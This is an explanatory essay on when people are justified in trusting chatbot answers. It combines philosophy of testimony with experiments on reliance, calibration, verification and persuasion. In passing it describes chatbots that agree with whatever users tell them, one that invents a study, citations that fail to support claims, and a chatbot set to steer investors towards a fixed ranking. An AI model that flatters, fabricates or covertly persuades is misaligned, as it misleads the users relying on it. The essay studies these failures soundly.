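Magnus's most interesting argument is against calibration. ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about values in science quite well, but it gave terrible answers about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that appears in only a handful of papers. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out just where the questioner's did, but this is quite likely with a chatbot, because the topics a layperson knows nothing about are often the ones on which little has been written. On sampling, Magnus says that asking several chatbots adds little, and that someone who goes on to consult better sources hardly needed the chatbot.

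His examples come from models that could not look anything up. Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages. The man still can't judge the trials, but he can open a link and see who published the page and whether it says what the chatbot reports. In Goldman's terms, part of the question has become exoteric. If the page belongs to a national health service, he can rely on the health service's authority instead of the chatbot's.

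Relying on a chatbot's citations often works, but not always. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which cited pages supported the claims between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the system. On another benchmark, which used tasks from real users, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. A missing source is a useful warning, since *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that claims without support in any page the chatbot had retrieved were less factual than the rest. A long list of links is little reassurance, since *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as research systems searched more deeply, their factual accuracy fell while surface measures of their citations stayed the same.

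Magnus's argument therefore still holds for an answer with no source, or with sources that nobody opens, but it is too pessimistic about a user who follows the links. Such a user can also answer the point about sampling, because he may not have known which page to look for until the chatbot found it.

### Does the user need to know why the source is reliable?

Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time about medicines, but the man has no evidence of this. Philosophers disagree about whether his belief is justified. *Externalists* say that it can be. The best-known externalist theory is *reliabilism*, which Goldman developed. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about that process. *Internalists* say that his belief is justified only if he has access to reasons for it.

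*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that language models meet at most the externalist standard. Someone who follows the proof of Pythagoras's theorem has what Hila calls reflective knowledge, while someone who accepts the theorem because the textbook is reliable does not. Hila thinks a language model is like the textbook. It passes on conclusions people have reached, but it has no access to the reasons those conclusions are true and cannot check evidence against the world. Like Hardwig, Hila accepts that people must take most of their beliefs from others. But Hila thinks knowledge grows only if somebody in each field still does the reasoning, and worries that reliable chatbots will tempt people to stop.

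An externalist can reply that people know it is raining by looking out of the window, though few could explain how their eyes work. Marchal and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI systems, holding that their outputs can be justified if the systems reliably track the truth, even without understanding it. Hila's argument also concerns reasons that the *model* lacks, but the user may still have some. Someone who has compared a thermometer with others has good reasons to believe its reading, though the thermometer itself has none. An internalist could accept a chatbot's answer on the same basis.

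The externalist's reply is good, but it does not help the man in practice. His belief may be justified if his chatbot is reliable, but not if it is unreliable, and he would feel equally sure either way. To find out whether the chatbot is reliable, he still needs the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list.

Reliabilists also have to say which process has to be reliable. The man's process could be described as asking a chatbot, asking this chatbot about medicines, or asking it whether someone with his medical history should take a statin. The proportion of right answers may differ for each description. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *generality problem*, and people face a version of it when they decide whether a benchmark score applies to their own question.

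### Ninety-five per cent of which questions?

Imagine a test of 1,000 questions about medicines on which a chatbot scores 95%.

| Type of question | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Unusual, no earlier bad reaction to a drug | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Unusual, with an earlier bad reaction | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A user can expect 98% of the answers to be right if they ask only common questions, and 68% if they ask only unusual ones in the same mix as the test. If the man once reacted badly to a similar drug, the figure closest to his case is 40%. He may well be in this position, because people have more reason to ask a chatbot when the leaflet in the box doesn't cover their situation.

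The narrowest category gives a less precise estimate, though. Eight right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 22% to 61%. The more closely a category matches the man's own case, the fewer test questions it contains, and there are probably none that match his exact question.

Scores for separate domains are a sensible compromise where they exist. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, the 15 models averaged 81% accuracy in labour law and 71% in procedural law. A user needs scores like these to apply Lange's condition about validated domains, but each is still an average within its domain.

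Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to test a single recommendation. They ask the model the same question several times, then reword it or reorder the options, then add plausible details, and finally move to related situations. A recommendation that changes under repetition or rewording gets no warrant. One that changes only when they add details gets conditional warrant, and one that holds up beyond that gets more. Across 100 choices between two options, people tended to agree with each other more when the model's recommendation had more warrant. This held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six.

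The method is better at exposing bad advice than at confirming good advice, because people can agree on a wrong recommendation and Ding's results show that a model can be consistently wrong. If the chatbot recommends the statin on Monday and advises against it on Tuesday, the man should not rely on either answer. If the recommendation changes only when he mentions his earlier reaction, he knows to ask the pharmacist about that reaction.

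## How does relying on a reliable source differ from deferring without reasons?

The man with the statin has a neighbour of the same age, with the same cholesterol and the same advice from his doctor. Both ask the same chatbot about the statin, and both believe its correct answer that the drug is probably worth taking. The man chose this chatbot because he had read an independent test of its answers about medicines. He also opened the page it cited and saw that it came from a health service. He would notice if the links stopped working or the advice began to change from day to day. The neighbour uses the chatbot because it came with his phone. He would have believed any other program that came with the phone, and would go on believing this one if it got much worse.

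A reliabilist who looked only at how often the chatbot is right would have to treat the two beliefs alike. Kappel, also a reliabilist, requires more in *Believing on Trust* (2014). He asks how Hardwig's scientists can know what their team has found when they often lack good evidence that their collaborators are competent and honest. He defines trust as a disposition to accept what a source says, which need not rest on any belief about the source. In his view, trust gives knowledge only if the source is trustworthy and the trust is both *discriminating* and *sensitive to defeaters*. Discriminating trust tends to pick out trustworthy sources, and trust is sensitive to defeaters if strong enough evidence against the source or the claim would overturn it. Kappel regards failing either condition as a form of gullibility, and the neighbour fails both.

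Kappel allows someone else to do the discriminating. If a hospital tested a dozen chatbots and put the best one on its website, a patient's trust in it could be discriminating even if he had never heard of the tests. This seems right about many ordinary patients. It is a weaker requirement than Hardwig's, which was that the layman have reasons to think that the expert has reasons. But such a patient also relies on the hospital to notice failures. If the hospital stops testing and tells nobody, his position becomes close to the neighbour's, though he himself has not changed.

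Coliva (2025) argues in *Hinge trust* that the most basic kind of trust comes before the ability to form justified beliefs, so it cannot depend on them. That is plausible for a small child learning to talk, but an adult choosing a chatbot already has plenty of justified beliefs to guide the choice, so the argument does not excuse the neighbour.

### Reasons for the claim and reasons for trusting the source

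Some of the man's reasons, such as the trials, his cholesterol and his uncle's muscle pain, concern statins. These are *reasons for the claim* or against it. Others, such as the chatbot's test score, concern the chatbot and are *reasons for trusting the source*. One way to tell them apart is to ask which would still count if the chatbot turned out to be worthless. A trial he had read about in a newspaper would, but the test score would not.

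Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a clinical trial has only the chatbot's word that the trial exists and found what the summary says, so the summary is good evidence only if the chatbot is reliable. But he may feel that he now has the evidence himself, which makes it harder to see that he is still relying on the chatbot.

In *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, Wallbank and Reisner describe a coffee taster who says she can taste how much of the ground coffee has dissolved into a cup. A listener can check her record with an instrument. Wallbank and Reisner argue that once he has given that record its proper weight, his trust in her adds no further evidence. They think trust can sometimes supply another kind of reason, but not one that makes her testimony more likely to be true. By the same reasoning, the neighbour's feeling of confidence in the chatbot is not evidence about statins.

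One piece of evidence can bear on both the claim and the source. The friend's big trial counts against the drug, and it also counts a little against the chatbot, which failed to mention it. Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue that almost all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think in light of one's evidence. If so, nobody can neatly separate evidence about the claim from evidence about the source. The man can still ask how much the trial should change his view of the drug and how much it should change his view of the chatbot.

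### An argument that lowers confidence from 90% to 75%

Suppose both men began with 50% confidence in the claim, and the chatbot's answer rightly raised it to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The friend then offers an argument that is three times as likely to exist if the claim is false as if it is true. If they give the argument its full weight, their odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose the chatbot has endorsed 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. If there is an argument of this kind against 20% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, then 180 true claims and 60 false ones have such an argument against them. The statin claim is one of these 240, of which 75% are true.

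This assumes that the chatbot had not taken the argument into account. If it had, it would already have rejected many of the false claims that the argument counts against. Among the claims it still endorsed, such arguments might then be no more common against false ones than against true ones. If they existed against 20% of each, they would apply to 180 true claims and 20 false ones, so 90% would be true. The man could then hear the argument, fail to answer it, and rightly remain 90% confident. But this holds only if the chatbot is as accurate on claims that face such an argument as it is on the rest, which requires more than having come across the argument.

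Now the friend shows them that this chatbot agrees with whatever people tell it. Both men had mentioned in their questions that their doctors recommended the drug, so the chatbot would have given the same answer whether or not the claim was true. This alone should return their confidence to 50% but no lower, because a source that agrees with everything provides no evidence that a claim is false. But the men have also lost their reason to think that the chatbot had dealt with the friend's argument, so that argument now counts in full and lowers their confidence to 25%.

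| What the user has to go on | Odds that the claim is true | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| His view at the start | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The chatbot's answer | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The answer, and an argument the chatbot had not considered | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The answer, and an argument the chatbot had considered and judged reliably | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| An answer from a chatbot that agrees with everything | 1 to 1 | 50% |
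| An answer from a chatbot that agrees with everything, and the argument | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Sycophancy is usually a matter of degree. If a chatbot agreed with 95% of the true claims people put to it and 70% of the false ones, its agreement would raise a user's confidence from 50% to about 58%.

Both men may stay at 90% after hearing the friend's argument, the man because he has reason to think that the chatbot took the trial into account, and the neighbour because he never doubts the chatbot. The difference appears when they learn that the chatbot agrees with everyone. The man's confidence then falls back, while the neighbour's doesn't change.

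Even so, the man shouldn't abandon the chatbot at the first complaint. If it got 900 of 1,000 test questions right, counting the study it invented about his friend's knee as another error makes that 900 out of 1,001, which is still about 90%. It is more serious if the chatbot reverses its advice when a user rewords the question, because the test may have used only neutrally worded questions. The neighbour might drop the chatbot at once because a stranger on a forum called it useless, but he would then be trusting the stranger as indiscriminately as he had trusted the chatbot. To tell the two men apart, an experimenter would have to give each of them both strong and weak evidence against the chatbot and see whether he treated the two kinds differently.

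### The dogmatism paradox

The man could stay at 90% because his source had already dealt with the argument. Several philosophers have asked whether people may ever ignore an argument without that assurance. Saul Kripke devised a paradox that seems to let anyone who knows something ignore all future evidence against it. Gilbert Harman published it in *Thought* (1973). If the man knows that the drug is worth taking, then it is worth taking, and any evidence against that is misleading. He can work this out before his friend speaks. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading, so he should disregard whatever his friend says.

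Harman replies that new evidence can change what a person knows. The man may know today that any evidence against the drug would be misleading. But once he hears the friend's argument, he may no longer know that the drug is worth taking. In that case, he also no longer knows that the argument is misleading.

If the man is 99% confident, one argument as strong as the friend's should lower his confidence to about 97%, and he may be tempted to ignore such a small change. But four independent arguments of that strength should lower it to 55%. If he ignores each one because he was nearly certain when he heard it, he will still be at 99%.

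Kripke's own paper, not published until 2011, contains a version that Harman's reply does not answer. While a person knows something, he could resolve never to look at evidence against it, so as not to lose the knowledge. But someone who weighs new evidence correctly can expect it to make his beliefs more accurate on average, even though it will sometimes mislead him. The resolution therefore makes sense only for people who expect to weigh the evidence badly, which many laypeople have good reason to expect.

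### Arguments that one cannot fault

Jeremy Fantl builds on this in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). For Fantl, being open-minded towards an argument means being willing to lose confidence if one finds every step convincing and cannot find a flaw. He thinks people sometimes should not be open-minded in this sense. Most people cannot say which step fails in Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they still know that things move. Fantl holds that people can also keep their knowledge of more controversial matters without finding the flaw in a counterargument. He thinks amateurs are often well placed to do this, because their failure to find a flaw is poor evidence that there is none. He adds that it can be dishonest to debate someone while pretending to be persuadable, so it may be better to decline.

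The point about amateurs is a good one, and it can be quantified. Suppose a clever opponent can argue against 80% of false claims and 60% of true ones in ways the man can't fault. Meeting such an argument should lower his confidence in a claim only from 90% to about 87%. An expert who could see through most bad arguments would have to give more weight to one they couldn't fault.

The comparison with Zeno is less helpful because everyone has overwhelming evidence of motion that does not depend on anyone's word, whereas the two men have little besides the chatbot's answer. They can reasonably keep their belief against an argument they cannot fault only if they have good reasons to trust the chatbot, and the neighbour has none. Simion argues in *Resistance to Evidence* that people are obliged to update their beliefs on available evidence that is *undefeated*, meaning that nothing else they have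 cancels its force. The man can meet this obligation without lowering his confidence if he has good reason to think that the chatbot has already dealt with the argument. Otherwise he should lower it by at least the three points.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander reaches a conclusion close to Fantl's. A friend had complained that many people lack the skill of believing valid arguments. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that this skill would be a disaster for most people. He thinks he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, and arguments had swayed him in the same way. Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he does not know, false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, so he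 should ignore how convincing they sound and accept what the specialists think.

If false claims are as likely as true ones to have a convincing argument against them, such an argument should not change the man's confidence. The same goes for convincing arguments *in favour* of a claim, including the chatbot's fluent paragraphs about statins. He can test this by asking it to argue the other side. If the second case is just as convincing, neither is much evidence, and he has only his reasons for trusting the source to go on. Alexander's policy therefore makes it more important to respond to undermining evidence, since a person who no longer listens to arguments has few other ways to find out that he is wrong.

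The policy also has limits. If specialists adopted it in their own fields, nobody would correct their mistakes, and Alexander says he is glad that some people never learn this helplessness. It is also unnecessary when a layperson can check the point at issue. If the friend says the leaflet in the box contains a warning against combining the drug with another one the man takes, the man can read it himself.

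### Sources that warn of opposing arguments

A source can also tell people in advance what its opponents will say. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, argues that such a warning can make it reasonable for listeners not to revise their beliefs much when they encounter the opposing evidence. Evidential preemption is different from the preemption that Zagzebski defends. Begby says that someone who is justified in believing a speaker is also justified in trusting the speaker's assessment of the evidence. So if the speaker adds that others will raise a certain point and that it is misleading, the listener should accept that too. Begby acknowledges that speakers can abuse such warnings, which he calls "epistemic grooming", but he thinks the warnings also help people with limited time and knowledge navigate complicated evidence.

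Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that a warning that others will disagree should itself lower the listener's confidence in the claim. A stranger who says "It is 2 o'clock" is easy to believe, but one who says "Other people may tell you it's 4, but I tell you it's 2" has given a reason to doubt her. If a professor of constitutional law warns people about what television pundits will say, they may disregard the pundits, but they could have done so without the warning because she knows more. If she warns that other professors of constitutional law will disagree, she reveals that equally expert people think she is wrong.

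Butzer also reports an objection from Thomas Kelly. In Kelly's example, two experts disagree, each is ready to warn listeners against the other, and a coin toss decides which one a listener meets first. It would be absurd for the toss to settle what the listener should believe. Begby agrees about this case, but says that a warning works if the listener has good reason to trust the first speaker and knows nothing about the second. Butzer answers that the listener has still learned from the warning that somebody disagrees, and should take that into account immediately. Meeting the second speaker later then changes little.

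In the statin example, Butzer's view implies that if the chatbot merely mentions the friend's argument, the man should drop to 75% when he reads about it and should not drop again when he hears it from his friend. This is right, but Butzer slightly undervalues warnings. A warning that describes the argument is some evidence that the source has considered it, and whether the source has considered it can determine whether the man should be at 75% or 90%. With chatbots this evidence is weak, because they can add a paragraph on possible objections to right and wrong answers alike. The man would learn more from a test of how often the chatbot is right on questions where good objections exist.

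### Echo chambers

Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* describes what can happen when people are warned against everyone outside their group. In an *epistemic bubble*, people do not hear opposing voices because their sources leave them out, whereas people in an *echo chamber* may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them. Supplying the missing information bursts a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen gives the real example of Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. One believer went there with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up. Users of the online forum where the theory had spread decided that he was an actor and took what he said as further proof.

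Nguyen, drawing on Begby, says that when outsiders object just as a group's leader predicted, the members gain some reason to trust the leader more. They gain very little, because a correct prediction supports the leader only if it was more likely to come true under his theory than under rival theories. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control all outsiders, and that the outsiders will deny it. Outsiders would deny it just as firmly if there were no ghosts. Butzer similarly says it would be absurd to trust a passer-by more because she correctly predicted that others would disagree with her about a court ruling.

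In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (2022), Begby argues that people can end up in echo chambers without being irrational. Political discussion mixes facts with values and contains much deliberate deception, so people have to choose whom to listen to, and at first they can judge others only by what they already believe. When those they choose agree with them, they reasonably become more confident. Nguyen's diet example shows a weakness in this argument. If someone picks advisers because they favour the Paleo diet, their agreement that it is the best diet is almost no evidence that it is. Begby's argument is stronger for questions that played no part in the choice, where the advisers' agreement is real evidence, but only if the beliefs used to pick them were fairly accurate.

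A chatbot that agrees with the man and leaves out the other side puts him in a bubble, but his friend can get him out by mentioning the trial. The friend would have a harder time if the chatbot had also taught him that people who question statins are liars or fools. He might then dismiss the friend's undermining evidence as another lie, and so lose his way of finding out that he had trusted the wrong source.

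### Trust that does not ask questions

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust in which a person is disposed to accept what a source says on some subject and to brush aside questions about whether to accept it. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope relies on it but does not yet trust it. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope, so she can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen argues that people with limited minds need to trust many things in this way, because reconsidering everything would leave them no time for anything else.

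Nguyen's account allows trust to rest on earlier checks, and strong enough reasons can still override it. The experienced climber isn't questioning her rope, but she had good grounds for trusting it and would stop if she saw it fraying. The neighbour, who isn't asking questions either, never had any grounds for his trust and would carry on despite a similar warning.

Chatbots are less suited to this kind of trust than ropes are. Damage to a rope is often visible, but a company can change a chatbot without its users noticing, as Nguyen remarks of Google's search engine. Nguyen also describes a memory researcher who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own is fallible, but does not question her recollection of what she had for breakfast. The man could likewise accept most of the chatbot's answers without questioning them, and still check from time to time how the current version performs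 in tests.

### Moral questions

A woman has found out all she can about her father's falls, his wishes and the cost of help at home. She asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move him into a care home against his will. It answers that it would not, and she believes this only because the chatbot said so. Sarah McGrath discusses this kind of deference in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). It is "pure" because the person already has the ordinary facts and defers only on the moral question. McGrath notes that this seems odd in a way that deferring about drugs does not. The oddness is puzzling because, if there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and it should be sensible to ask them.

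Alison Hills offers an explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat until a reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, and she believes the friend without thinking it through. Hills grants that Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks *moral understanding*, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. Hills thinks this matters because a good person acts for the right reasons and can justify what she does to others. The woman with the frail father cannot do either. She can only tell him that a chatbot said it was all right, and if his balance improves next month, she won't know whether the answer still holds.

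Another explanation is that moral advisers are hard to check. Nguyen suggests that morality may be a "cognitive island", a subject on which no observation can show whether a supposed expert is one. No instrument can test a moral adviser's judgement as one can test the coffee taster's. If Nguyen is right, people who defer on moral questions will more often do so without reasons, however good the advice is.

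Paulina Sliwa takes the opposing side in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). Sliwa argues that people often ask for moral advice and are often right to, for example when their own interests cloud their judgement. The woman may be too tired of looking after her father to judge the question fairly. David Enoch argues that when a moral mistake would harm other people and someone else is less likely to make it, a person who insists on deciding for herself is putting her own understanding ahead of their welfare. These arguments are convincing when there are grounds for trusting the adviser. The woman may have an aunt who faced the same decision with two parents and has shown good judgement before. Hills could reply that the woman should still try to understand the aunt's reasons, which she can do after taking the advice.

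The woman has less evidence about the chatbot, but she can look for signs that it is unreliable without knowing the right answer. She can start a new conversation and present the same facts from her father's side. If the chatbot says it would be wrong for his daughter to move him, at least one of its two answers is mistaken, and she should go back to what she thought before she asked. If it gives the same answer, it may still be wrong, but she has some evidence that it was not just siding with her.

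## How well do users match their trust to a chatbot's accuracy?

A person with good reasons to trust a chatbot in general still has to decide whether to believe each answer. A man asking about his statin may know that the chatbot gets nine in ten medical questions right without being able to tell which answers are wrong. Another user might happen to feel 90% sure of everything that a 90% accurate chatbot tells him. His confidence would be correct on average, but he would still accept every one of its mistakes.

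### Taking good advice and refusing bad advice

How often people agree with an AI says little about their reliance on it, since they may have held the same view already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues avoid this problem in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) by asking people for their own answer first, then showing them the AI's answer and letting them revise. They leave out the cases in which the AI merely confirms the first answer, and calculate two rates from the rest:

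- The *AI-reliance rate* covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- The *self-reliance rate* covers cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A perfect user would have an AI-reliance rate and a self-reliance rate of 100%. Suppose a user disagrees with an AI on 30 yes/no questions. The AI is right on 20 of them, and he switches to its answer on 16 of those, so his AI-reliance rate is 80%. He was right on the other ten but keeps his answer on only four, so his self-reliance rate is 40%. His main problem is overreliance, because he accepted most of the wrong advice. He ends up with 20 right answers out of 30, the same number he would have got by switching every time.

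With a more accurate AI, the same rates would make him worse off than if he had always deferred. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, they disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI is right on 27 of those. Compared with always deferring, a user who accepted 80% of the good advice and refused 40% of the bad would lose 5.4 right answers and save 2.8, so he would get about 87 right instead of 90. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so his would not qualify.

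In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. People who saw only its verdicts had an AI-reliance rate of 30%, meaning they switched to its answer in 30% of the cases where it was right, and a self-reliance rate of 72%, meaning they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where it was wrong. The researchers conclude that these people relied on the AI too little but were good at recognising wrong advice. The second conclusion is doubtful, because they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They were reluctant to switch at all and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Another group, who also saw which words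 had most influenced the classifier, did only slightly better, switching to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time.

Psychologists had seen people rely both too little and too much on computers well before chatbots became common. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*. After people had watched a statistical model make mistakes, many preferred a human forecaster, even one they had seen do worse. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The findings are compatible because the aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm fail. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may also be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. A user who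 cannot see most of a chatbot's mistakes about medicines has few occasions to become averse to it.

### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability it gave to the option it chose, which is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the wording of the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose by not seeing the probability.

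In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The team compared users' and models' confidence with the share of answers that were right. For example, if users are on average 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% are right, they are off by 30 points. Users were much further off than the models, and on the exam questions this was mainly because users were overconfident. The team calls this difference between users and models the *calibration gap*.

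They also measured a *discrimination gap*, based on how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone guessing would favour the right answer half the time.

| Model and type of question | Share of answers that were right | Model's confidence favours the right answer | Users' confidence favours the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 75% | 59% |
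| PaLM2, exam questions | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Small GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 78% | 59% |

The calibration gap probably exaggerates how overconfident people are in ordinary use. The team deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and participants had no way of knowing that the answers would be so poor. All three models are also out of date. Current models get far more of these questions right, so high confidence in their answers is less of a mistake. The discrimination gap is more worrying, because people could barely pick out the errors when about half the answers were wrong, and they have no obvious reason to do better when errors are rare.

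A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure". With GPT-3.5, for example, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People were less confident when the model expressed doubt. But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The man with the statin read several paragraphs before he accepted the conclusion, and some of his confidence may have come from the length of the explanation.

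Steyvers and colleagues then examined the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match, for instance where people had read "I am not sure" and the model's probability was low. Both gaps shrank. This is good evidence that chatbots could communicate their uncertainty better, but people did not reach better answers. On the exam questions, participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. For users in that position, an accurate expression of doubt is useful mainly as a reason to consult another source.

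### Do explanations help?

Experiments give little sign that explanations help users notice a chatbot's mistakes, though bad reasoning could in principle give a mistake away. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

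In other experiments, explanations improved one rate but worsened the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to a higher AI-reliance rate than explanations based on features alone, but a lower self-reliance rate than no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown alongside confidence scores had the opposite effect, leading people to keep more of their own right answers but also reject more of the AI's right answers.

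These results suggest that explanations often change how willing people are to follow an AI without making them much better at choosing when to do so. Greater willingness helps if people were rejecting too much good advice, as in the hotel experiment, but does harm if they were already accepting nearly everything. Before adding explanations to a system, a designer therefore needs to know both how often users reject its good advice and how often they accept its bad advice, which a single figure for how often they follow it doesn't show.

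### When users can check the answer

In most experiments on reliance, people can consult only the AI, whereas chatbot users can usually check other sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants do so in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1-based chatbot already on the screen. Everyone saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants had a neutral version of the chatbot, and others had a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Participants could ask the chatbot more, search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

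Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the individual. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and its warmth had no detectable effect on checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". However, participants answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have reported low trust because they had checked and found errors.

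The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened. This matters for the reply to Magnus, which depended on users following the links. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a similar figure for Google's AI summaries, where fewer than 1% of searchers clicked through to check the source.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, checking ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, but the questions were designed to make checking difficult. The researchers chose topics on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a study from 2001, but many pages credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in a better-known study from 2006. Somebody who doubted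 the chatbot's answer of elephants could easily find a page that agreed with it. Somebody checking a chatbot's claim about a common drug on a health service's website would probably do better. Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on medical questions, in which web searches reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy, but people with access to the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

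People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with such tools. But in their analysis, a given person did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than on those where they opened fewer. The people who habitually consult several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task. Models from different companies also share many errors, so a second chatbot's agreement would be weak evidence.

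People who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Because it was right half the time, the two effects roughly cancelled out. With a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, more trusting people would probably be more accurate overall. Judgements about particular questions were no more useful. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its wrong answers, but also much more likely to reject its right ones, and they were slightly less accurate overall. They gave these ratings after answering, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. People who felt familiar with a topic were worse at rejecting wrong answers about it. People who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong. They did not check more often, so they may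 have been better at judging what they found.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives modest evidence that people agree somewhat more with a warm chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement with wrong answers, a statistically significant effect. The estimate for right answers was nearly as large but just missed significance, and the effect for all answers together was not significant. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers, but the experiment does not show that warmth has a larger effect when a chatbot is mistaken.

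### Following advice without rating it more highly

Financial advice is harder to score because several choices may be reasonable. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three real but anonymized pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The evidence could support any order. Participants then discussed their ranking with a chatbot built on GPT-5.4, which argued for an order the researchers had fixed in advance. Afterwards, they ranked the companies again. For half the participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to personal details such as job, age, income and values. It recommended an order in the same way and drew on the same evidence for everyone.

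Of the people who heard the personalised arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. They also moved further towards the chatbot's ranking. Yet they did not think any better of its advice. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rightness of its ranking at 5.42 on average, against 5.38 in the other group, and their trust in its performance at 5.41, against 5.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did notice the chatbot's influence, though. When Rahman and colleagues asked how much it had influenced them, their average answer was 5.20, against 4.46 in the other group.

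People whose first ranking was furthest from the chatbot's moved furthest towards it, but rated its ranking as less right than other people did. Some of that movement is arithmetic, since a person who already agrees with the chatbot cannot move closer. But the people who began furthest away also made larger changes to their ratings of how likely they were to invest, and their starting ranking did not limit how much those ratings could change.

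The experiment does not show overreliance, because there was no correct ranking. The chatbot, unlike a default one, also had instructions to argue for its ranking. The personalised arguments changed how people ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each one. People risked no money by reordering three similar companies, and they may be harder to persuade when their own money is at stake.

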